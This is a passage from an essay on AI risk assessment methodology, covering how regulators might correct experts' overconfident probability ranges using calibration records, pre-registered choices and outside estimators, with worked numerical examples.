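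Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, describe calibrating such artificial experts against known answers as a key unresolved challenge. They add that groups of human experts disagree so much on these topics that the human baseline is also uncertain.

Human panels could fairly easily add calibration questions, which might cover unpublished benchmark results, reported cybercrime losses or the outcomes of experiments on AI-assisted hacking. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is already building a similar record. Its members estimate catastrophe risks and also forecast Forecasting Research Institute questions that will have answers within a few years. For quantities such as losses, these records would pass the tests on form, and they come from the same people whose risk estimates need calibrating. They would still fail the tests on horizon and feedback for a catastrophe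 in 2100, and skill at predicting fraud losses may not carry over to predicting such a catastrophe.

Another approach is to prevent narrow ranges instead of correcting them. In a pilot on technology forecasting, forecasters who received briefings on the policy, economic and social factors that could affect a technology's future gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Such briefings suit AI risk, where many surprises could come from governments and markets, but wider ranges are better only if the original ones were too narrow.

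### Keeping the result out of the choice

An analyst who sees the corrections before choosing a record can justify almost any conclusion. Seven of the 12 corrections calculated for the imaginary company would let it release its system. The analyst should therefore publish the choice of record before anyone calculates its effect. The announcement must include details such as which cases to exclude, what probability to attach to an old low–high range and whether to average in percentages or log-odds, because any of these can change the verdict. Ideally, the person choosing the record would not have seen the company's estimate.

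Shlyakhter thought it would often be best for the experts, instead of the decision-makers, to add the safety factor, but he also advised publishing the uncorrected estimate. This helps prevent a regulator from widening a range that the experts have already widened, which would make it too wide. The experts should report the range before and after their own adjustment, so that a regulator can apply the historical factor to the unadjusted range.

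The analyst should also show the result under several records. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that disagree about the size of a risk may still agree about which precaution works best, and that this agreement can matter more for a decision than the exact figures. Corrections for overconfidence don't always preserve such rankings. Suppose company A estimates a risk of 0.1% with an upper bound of 0.3%, and company B estimates 0.2% with an upper bound of 0.35%. Before correction, A's upper bound is lower than B's. The factor from physical measurements raises A's upper bound to 0.84% and B's to 0.59%. The factor from population projections raises them to 8.6% and 2.0%. A regulator who saw only the corrected figures would think B was clearly safer, but B may just have stated a narrower range.

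If the results differ, a single average may hide that. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that policymakers and risk analysts don't have to rely on experts' probabilities, and promotes other tools for handling uncertainty. For example, a regulator could report the lowest and highest corrected bounds without saying how likely each is.

The remaining objection is that if companies know a regulator will double the width of their ranges, they can cancel the correction by halving the ranges beforehand. Keeping the factor secret would work only once, and raising it would encourage companies to narrow their ranges further.

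Calibration questions discourage this strategy. In the classical model, experts get the best score in the long run by stating what they really believe. If a well-calibrated expert halves the width of every 90% range, about 41% of true values will fall outside the ranges, instead of 10%. On ten questions that means about four misses, and honest 90% ranges would produce four or more only about 1% of the time. The expert would probably lose most or all of their weight.

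This works only if experts treat the calibration questions and the catastrophe question alike. A company's analysts could give honest ranges for last year's cybercrime losses but a very narrow one for the risk from their own product, because they know nobody will score that estimate. The regulator could make this less likely by taking the risk estimate from people outside the company who have no stake in the release.
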